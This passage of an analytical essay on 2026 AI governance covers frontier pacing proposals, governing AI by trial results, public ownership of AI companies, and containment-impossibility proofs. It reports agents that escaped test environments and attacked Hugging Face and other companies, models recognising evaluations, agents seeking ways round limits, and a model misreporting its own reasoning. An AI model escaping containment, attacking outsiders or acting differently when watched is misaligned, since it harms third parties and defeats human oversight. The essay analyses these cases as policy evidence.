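On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in response to this problem. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*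 notes that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. They want governments to have the means to slow development, and leave open when anyone should use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei's September essay goes further by calling for a slowdown now, in three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that others can verify what it promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
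2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development needs pacing and promised to let evaluators in too, but he did not endorse the whole plan. Neither did Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

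### What had happened by December 2026

Anthropic carried out much of the first step in October. It gave office space and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see the models' architecture. The other two steps had not produced binding limits on the pace of development, although the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

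On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days.

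If each generation of models must wait W days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 365/W generations a year, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's rule will therefore make little difference while a new generation takes months to build. It would matter if AI cut that time to days, but 26 generations a year could still be far more than people could study properly.

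Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far. Anthropic has moved some staff to alignment and security and plans to move another 100, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

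### Objections to pacing

Critics point out that the companies asking for a slowdown are still racing. Anthropic released two new frontier models and sold shares to the public for the first time in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company winning the race should not be trusted to police it. The prisoner's dilemma offers a partial defence, since a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still compete until there is one. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it does not count against a law.

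But a law might favour the companies that are already ahead. In *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the aggregator site Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that such rules would let incumbents shut out competitors and that Amodei ignores the danger of officials abusing their power. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to hold companies liable even if they comply with the new one. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to request either. Exempting small companies doesn't fully answer Le Pogam, though, because a rule that slowed every frontier developer equally would tend to preserve their order, with Anthropic near the top.

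Governments may also refuse to slow down. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei argues that export controls can protect America's lead during a slowdown. But according to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, less than the year or two he wants to gain. A one- to two-year American slowdown would therefore need China's cooperation, and the export controls give China a reason to withhold it.

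Supporters of pacing also have no agreed test for whether understanding has caught up. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But these tests measure what a model can do, and a model could pass them even if its developer didn't understand it at all. One of Amodei's principles for a law would require developers to meet safety thresholds before they advance further, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the risk reports Amodei also wants would be hard to game. He complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that it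 can't.

Regulators could base a test on Anthropic's exercise with planted flaws. Outside teams would have to find a set share of the flaws that another team had hidden in some of a group of models, without being told which ones. This would measure understanding more directly than a capability test does. However, passing would show only that the teams could find the kinds of flaw that people had thought to plant, and training might produce other kinds.

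## The view that AI can be governed without being explained

If governments could judge AI by its results, as they already judge many medicines, they would not have to wait for interpretability research. People who think AI can be governed this way mostly accept that frontier models are opaque, but they deny that opacity is unusual or that it leaves institutions helpless.

### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

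The philosopher Alex London made the medical case for this view in 2019. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, because they know the forces on it and the strength of its materials, and people tend to expect the same of every expert. London argues that doctors often can't do this. One of his examples is lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, although researchers are still uncertain why it works. By the 1970s, controlled trials had shown that patients who kept taking it relapsed far less often than those who switched to a placebo.

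Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers once gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, a careful test is worth more than a plausible theory. Patients will suffer if hospitals reject an accurate system in favour of a less accurate one that is easier to explain.

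Under his proposal, regulators would approve a black-box system only for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, after a trial comparing it with the care patients already receive. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

A case from the 1990s shows why the choice of task matters. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as lower risk than average. This matched its training records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London answers that the network accurately predicted deaths under existing treatment, and nobody had validated it for deciding who needed treatment. That is a fair answer once someone has noticed the problem. The researchers noticed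 it because another model had learned the same pattern and expressed it as a readable rule.

### A standard that people do not meet

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. A loan officer who turns down an applicant can give a reason, but it may not be the real one. They quote a researcher who thinks the first few seconds matter a lot, so a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one. People often mistake their own motives and invent a respectable reason afterwards without meaning to lie. Claude made a similar error when it gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

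Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They think the explanation should resemble the reasons a judge or an official gives, and that describing the network's internal workings would rarely help. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people may demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

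Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as AI but denies that both should therefore be held to the same standard. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so people have a fair idea of what another person's hidden reasoning could lead to. A prejudiced loan officer is usually prejudiced in familiar ways, which colleagues and courts know to look for. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so they could discriminate in ways nobody has thought to check.

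Scale adds to Hill's objection. A loan officer's mistakes affect only the applicants that officer sees, while a bank can repeat a model's mistake with every customer. The double-standard argument is strongest where a person would otherwise make the same decision and someone can compare the person's record with the model's. It is much weaker for an agent doing things that no person has done before.

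### Models that people can read

Zerilli and colleagues accept that methods people can inspect tend to predict less well than deep neural networks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this for many high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argues that courts, banks and hospitals should use models that people can read in full instead of trying to explain black boxes. She points out that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model.

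Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search records from Florida for a short list of rules that predicted as accurately as possible. The resulting list predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

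- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Both were wrong about a third of the time, but a defendant's lawyer can read the rules and object to them.

The records suited this approach because they formed a table whose columns already meant something, such as age or number of offences. Rudin reports that simple methods often do about as well as neural networks on such data. She attributes this to many different models fitting the data almost equally well, which makes it likely that at least one of them is simple. The pneumonia case supports her, because in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a newer kind of readable model predicted deaths about as well as opaque methods. Doctors therefore no longer had to give up accuracy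 to see what the model had learned about asthma.

Text has no such columns. The word "bank" means one thing next to "river" and another next to "loan", and the best reply to a question can depend on thousands of earlier words in combination. To handle this, a language model forms its own concepts during training. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a letter or repair a program, so Rudin could not compare a language model's accuracy with that of a readable alternative.

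Her evidence still counts against using a language model to score defendants or loan applicants, because a readable model could do that job. For work that only a language model can do, people may have to settle for approximate explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even these can make doctors more accurate when they work with AI.

### AI as normal technology

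Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

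Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so control should concentrate there. In 2024 they wrote that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things. For instance, an email asking a customer to pay an invoice may be ordinary business or fraud, and the model that drafts it often cannot distinguish the two. The customer's bank has a better chance of catching the fraud when the payment goes to an unfamiliar account. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) adds that people can control AI without first aligning it with human values, and that this doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

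They also expect society to have time to adapt. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. A better model speeds up only the start of this process. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors surveyed in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

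For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In an essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they contrast this with trying to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and rivals match the leading models within months. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of dangerous models only briefly, and could stop working if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Resilience spreads the defences across many organisations. For example, hospitals and power companies would use AI to find flaws in their own software, and suppliers would screen orders for synthetic biological materials.

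Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a precedent software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this earlier transition was painful, and that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved.

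### How these claims fared in 2026

Their prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose call for stronger government action prompted the May essay, agreed that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

The July attack on Hugging Face posed more of a challenge to the claim that risks arise at deployment. It happened during internal tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company had not released. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools is already a form of deployment, and that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. But if giving an agent tools counts as deployment, governments would have to oversee work inside developers' laboratories,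 much as supporters of pacing propose. A leading developer's failure to isolate its own models also makes it harder to believe that control is fairly easy.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. AI could be a normal technology in that sense and still be very dangerous.

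Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers either, because a criminal has no organisation to retrain, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the May essay. They rely on resilience instead, but they describe the American government's efforts to build it as underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the government handles badly. Their case against restricting models would be stronger if they compared restrictions with the resilience governments are likely to deliver, rather than the resilience governments could deliver at their best.

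Recursive self-improvement is the largest threat to their view. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it and that outside limits would restrain AI even if they did, though they admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as self-improvement. Amodei believes self-improvement has begun. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer some evidence against a sudden break. In their experiment, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced, even though AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

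### Well-behaved systems that do harm together

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that institutions change in response to AI and can create new risks as they change. His central argument is that alignment does not "compose", meaning that even if inspectors could verify that every system behaved well by itself, they would not have verified what the systems do together.

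Pricing software is a simple example. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's program always charges 25% more than the first. Each time both programs update, the price rises by a factor of 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. A £20 book will cost more than £1,400 after 20 rounds, although each program does exactly what its owner asked. Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers' programs raised the price of a biology book about flies to more than $23 million.

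A system can also create a harmful feedback loop with its surroundings. Großmann cites research on software used to direct police patrols. Officers record more crime in the places they visit most, and the software then sends more officers there. This can happen even if the records are accurate for the places police patrol.

He also cites an experiment with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Groups of these agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites on groups of agents establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore show that safety training for each agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by the group, but not that perfectly aligned agents can combine to do harm.

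If he is right, no test before release can determine whether a system is safe, because its safety depends partly on what other systems and people do later. He wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society and repeated decisions about which uses to restrict. His argument also counts against a moratorium that would end once researchers had "solved" alignment.

### Where the medical analogy holds

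In medicine, too, two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Doctors consult lists of known interactions, which remain useful because the drugs stay the same, whereas developers replace frontier AI models every few months. By 19 November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new ones, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. If a model were tested for several years, as some drugs are, it would be replaced before the trial ended.

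Unlike a drug, a model with evaluation awareness can also recognise that it is being tested. An agent pursues goals, which a drug doesn't, so it might look for a way round a limit that stood between it and the result it was trained to achieve. A doctor who limits a patient's dose of lithium doesn't face that risk. Drugs mainly harm the people who take them, but Hugging Face was attacked by models it wasn't using.

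Hospitals can overcome some of these differences. They can buy a fixed version of a model and retest it before accepting an update. This takes far less time than a drug trial because they can test the model on thousands of stored scans instead of waiting for patients to recover. They can also run it silently alongside their doctors and compare the results later, so that the model receives the same kind of cases as in normal use, with no obvious sign of a test. If the model can only give a doctor a score, its goals matter little.

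Employees may be a better comparison for agents, because they have goals of their own and often behave better when someone is watching. Employers manage them by limiting their authority and auditing their work. But Hill's objection applies here too, because employers draw on long experience of how people behave.

The medical analogy fits best where a fixed system does one measurable task, people soon learn whether it was right, and each mistake affects few people. Screening retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease is a good example. Even within medicine, the analogy weakens as a system gains freedom to act. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The analogy is weakest for general-purpose agents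 with internet access, which have no single task to test and could cause harm too rare or too large for a trial to measure.

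## The view that AI beyond private control should be publicly owned

Governments find it hard to write rules for general-purpose agents, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do. Supporters of public ownership want the state to own these systems, or the companies that build them, and make the decisions itself. In 2026 a US Senate bill proposed public ownership, and OpenAI reportedly offered the government some of its shares. The proposals differ greatly in what the state would own and what it could decide. Most focus more on wealth and power than on whether anyone can control AI.

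### What the state would own and decide

The mildest proposal leaves private companies alone. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that the American government should build its own language models and decide how to train them. It would not need to own chip factories or data centres. Private companies would have to match the public models or lose customers. Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, which researchers trained on public supercomputers with properly licensed data. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. A public option might push companies to behave better, but it would not give the state power to stop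 a dangerous private system.

A second proposal is for the state to hold a small share of each leading company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that companies could give up a few per cent in return for public computing power, contracts or other support. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the government would have no special power over the models' output. The state would therefore receive some of the profits but have almost no control over the companies. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), OpenAI proposed a stake of this size, 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. President Trump has described the idea as "almost a partnership with the American public".

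Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have much more power. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis of the bill, explains that companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government, so an investor who had owned 10% would be left with 5%. The tax would also apply to later share issues, keeping the public's stake at half.

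A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them. The president would nominate its members from a list from Congress, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One member would be an expert in AI safety. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also choose directors for each company's board, who would have to pursue these goals even when they conflict with the company's financial interests.

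Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, says that the government would have equal representation on each board and could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Half the votes could defeat a shareholder resolution that needed a majority, but not pass one. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to train a particular model. The government could stop a dangerous model only if its directors learned of the plan and the decision reached the board.

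Full nationalisation would remove that difficulty, because a sole owner can replace the managers, choose what to train and shut a project down. In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry, comparing it to nuclear weapons and central banks. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising the two companies if investors abandoned them, turning their research into national laboratories under Congress and running their computing like a public water or electricity supply.

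None of these plans was close to becoming law by December 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and shows no action since the day he introduced it, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that Congress's research service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November and could reintroduce it, but the early plans described in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) focus on investigations, chip exports and safety incident reporting.

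### The argument from the limits of control

None of these advocates sets out a complete argument from the limits of control to public ownership. Such an argument would need something like the following steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced AI systems.
2. If control failed, the harm could fall on everyone, including people who had no say in building the systems.
3. Regulators cannot specify safe conduct in advance or check that companies keep to it.
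4. Private owners gain from taking the risk, because they keep the profits and bear only part of the harm.
5. A public owner would take account of the harm to everyone, and could stop a system without first writing a rule against it.
6. A public owner should therefore decide whether to build and run such systems.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, states more of this view than anyone else. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he points to the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments and attacked other companies. He adds that the victims "never consented to be part of the experiment", and that competition makes caution a liability. Senator Sanders mentions the danger of losing control in one sentence, describing a "very real fear" that AI smarter than people could come to act independently. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher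 who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but Ackerman also wonders whether such warnings are a way to attract investors.

All these accounts leave out the claim that regulators cannot specify or check safe conduct. The argument for public ownership depends on that claim, because if regulators could do both, the state would not have to own AI. Schneier and Nathan Sanders came closest to making it in 2023, when they wrote that a government that only bought private models would lack detailed insight into their workings and training. Daalder almost implies the opposite, since he admires the inspection of nuclear plants and the testing of drugs, and complains that governments require nothing similar of AI companies.

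The claim about private owners' incentives is easier to defend. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 billion but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, twice the gain. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss would be only $10 billion, and it would expect to profit by going ahead. A public owner that counted all the damage would not go ahead.

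The step from there to public ownership is the weakest in the argument. If nobody can guarantee control of a system, a state laboratory that trained it would run the same risk as a company. Ownership would let a government block a system without proving that anyone had broken a rule, which is useful when nobody can say exactly what safe conduct is. But a licensing authority could have that power too. In October 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal published a framework for AI charters that would leave companies in private hands. She had not introduced it as a bill by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

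The limits of control therefore support a public veto over dangerous systems more directly than they support public ownership. To justify ownership, its advocates would have to show from the record of state-owned companies that state owners make safer decisions than licensed private ones.

### Grounds that do not depend on uncontrollability

Senator Sanders mainly argues that the public should share in AI companies' wealth because they built their models from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a yearly dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz came up with the idea of a tax paid in shares. The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To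 Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026) quotes their view that the tax rate should give the public enough of a voice to address AI's harms and enough profit to compensate workers and creators.

Other advocates give different reasons for public ownership. Baig and Annett argue that public money paid for much of the research behind AI, and that a few companies' economic power could become political power. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to bail out the AI industry, they should own it. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) objects to Canada's dependence on American companies.

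Nearly all of these arguments would still hold if engineers solved the control problem. The public would have contributed just as much data and research, and the argument about concentrated power would become stronger, because a company would have more power with an AI it fully controlled than with one it could not always control. Even the safety concerns that Baig and Annett raise are largely about criminals or terrorists using AI to attack power grids or design a pathogen, and a controllable AI would be at least as useful to them.

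Schneier and Nathan Sanders rely least on the argument that AI cannot be controlled. They would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic because many people find the companies' products useful, but the companies may never make a lasting profit. They also call the goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence "fanciful", so fear of losing control of such a system cannot be their reason.

On 23 September, Senator Sanders introduced a separate bill for the most dangerous systems. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary, the bill would bar companies from training or modifying any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders evidently does not expect half-ownership to be enough by itself.

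### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Daalder argues for state ownership mainly by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Governments do not let private companies own nuclear weapons, and Amodei has written that the most powerful AI may be starting to resemble the material for making them. Daalder concludes that states should own the most powerful AI too. He admits that he has no tidy plan, but before Anthropic went public he suggested that it could sell itself to the European Union instead. Its rivals would still have been privately owned.

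Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, which states everywhere control because it can supply electricity or destroy cities. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) replies, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI has no equivalent of uranium, which guards can fence off and inspectors can track. AI's code and know-how have already spread to thousands of researchers and, through free Chinese models, to computers around the world. Daalder himself says the barriers to building advanced AI are falling every month.

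This reply is convincing for models that people have already downloaded, but less so for the next frontier model, which a handful of companies will train on huge numbers of chips. Khanna accepts that the comparison partly holds there. His objection is also a problem for his own proposal that governments test and certify high-risk systems before anyone uses them, because governments could not certify every copy on a private laptop any more than they could own it.

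The nuclear precedent also supports licensing as much as ownership. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences. State ownership of nuclear weapons did not prevent an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Daalder says it failed because it required the only country with the bomb to give up its advantage in return for a promise. Governments that owned AI companies might fear each other as much as the companies now fear their competitors, and take the same risks.

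### Objections from liberty and innovation

Some critics, including Adam Thierer in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reject even small amounts of public ownership on principle. Thierer argues that markets discover what works by letting companies try many ideas, most of which fail. Under public ownership, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He also thinks government control of information technology endangers free speech. People increasingly get answers and news from AI models, so a government that controlled the models could influence what people believe. Thierer would address concerns about AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

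Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* disputes Senator Sanders's claim that training on humanity's work gives the public a right to own the result. It argues that everyone who makes something new draws on earlier work, and that this creates no debt. It also accuses him of a "fantasy of certainty" about which companies will matter. In the 2010s, politicians treated Facebook's dominance as permanent, but the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Turning Facebook into a regulated utility might have preserved its position.

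Advocates can partly answer the Facebook example, because the Sanders bill would not require officials to pick winners. Any company would owe the tax once its AI revenue reached the threshold. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict AI will destroy many people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. This argument has some force against complaints about fairness, but it doesn't show that training on shared knowledge creates a right to own a company.

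Advocates reply to the objection about political misuse that private control also endangers liberty. Senator Sanders objects that a few billionaires now decide everyone's future behind closed doors. Schneier and Nathan Sanders conceded in 2023 that the American government is not perfectly transparent and does not reliably protect people's data, but they thought it riskier to leave AI entirely to the technology companies. Their public option answers the objection about speech better than nationalisation does, because people who distrusted the government's model could use a private one. Senator Sanders's bill instead limits each party's seats on the commission, which would make it harder for one party to take control, although four members of the same party would still be a majority.

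Some writers on the left share the worry about state power. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI after the state took it over. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) prefers purpose trusts, which would put a range of public purposes ahead of profit and let different approaches to AI coexist.

Kalash would prevent political misuse by keeping the state's shares passive. But a fund with no votes could not use its shares to stop a dangerous training run, and the argument from the limits of control requires that power. The government could instead hold a veto only over training runs, with no say in what models tell their users. Officials would find it difficult to keep the two apart because training shapes what a model says.

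Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that public AI might develop more slowly, but think wider access would be worth it. They point out that open-source programmers often innovate without a profit motive, and that American national laboratories contributed to spaceflight and nuclear power. Khanna thinks AI from nationalised laboratories may be safer but would very likely arrive later and be less capable.

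For people who fear losing control of AI, one purpose of public ownership is to slow development. Senator Sanders says Americans must be able to "slow it down". But the dividend he promises them depends on the value of the AI companies, and that value could fall if the commission slowed development. The commission would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and the bill's summary does not rank them.

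## Do the undecidability theorems apply to real AI systems?

The four positions disagree partly about whether the limits on control are permanent. A mathematical proof would be the best evidence that they are, and several papers claim to supply one. All of them build on a result Alan Turing published in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that only counts down from ten to zero will finish, while one whose only instruction is to go back to the start will run forever. For many programs, it is harder to tell from the code whether they will stop. The halting problem is the question of whether a single procedure could take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop.

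Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose a programmer had one, called Halts. The programmer could use it inside another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program as its input and does the following:

1. It uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

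Now the programmer runs Contrary on its own code. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halts predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no version of Halts can always be right.

Running a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop a minute later.

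In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose someone had a procedure that could tell whether any given program ever outputs 7. They could take a program that might not halt and write a new one that runs it, discards its output and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 only if the old one halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

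### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the same method to AI, and a journal published their article in 2021. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that begins by running T on I. This part is isolated from the outside world, so it can't harm anyone.
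3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if T stops, so anyone who used Harm to check HaltHarm would also learn whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can tell this for every program, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but applying it to superintelligence requires a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They count the machine as contained only if some strategy blocks it whenever it would harm people and lets it act in all other cases. No procedure can do both in every case, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

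An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, so this assumption is not specific to superintelligence. If the theorem made advanced AI uncontrollable, it would make office software uncontrollable too. The definition of containment is also unusually demanding. Keeping the machine switched off would not count as containment, because it would block harmless actions as well.

### A program that nobody can certify

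Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example closer to how people use AI agents today. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. No program may ever perform a certain forbidden act, which he calls opening the safe.

Suppose the assistant submits a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution. The program is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a gatekeeper can understand every line of code and still not know whether to let it run.

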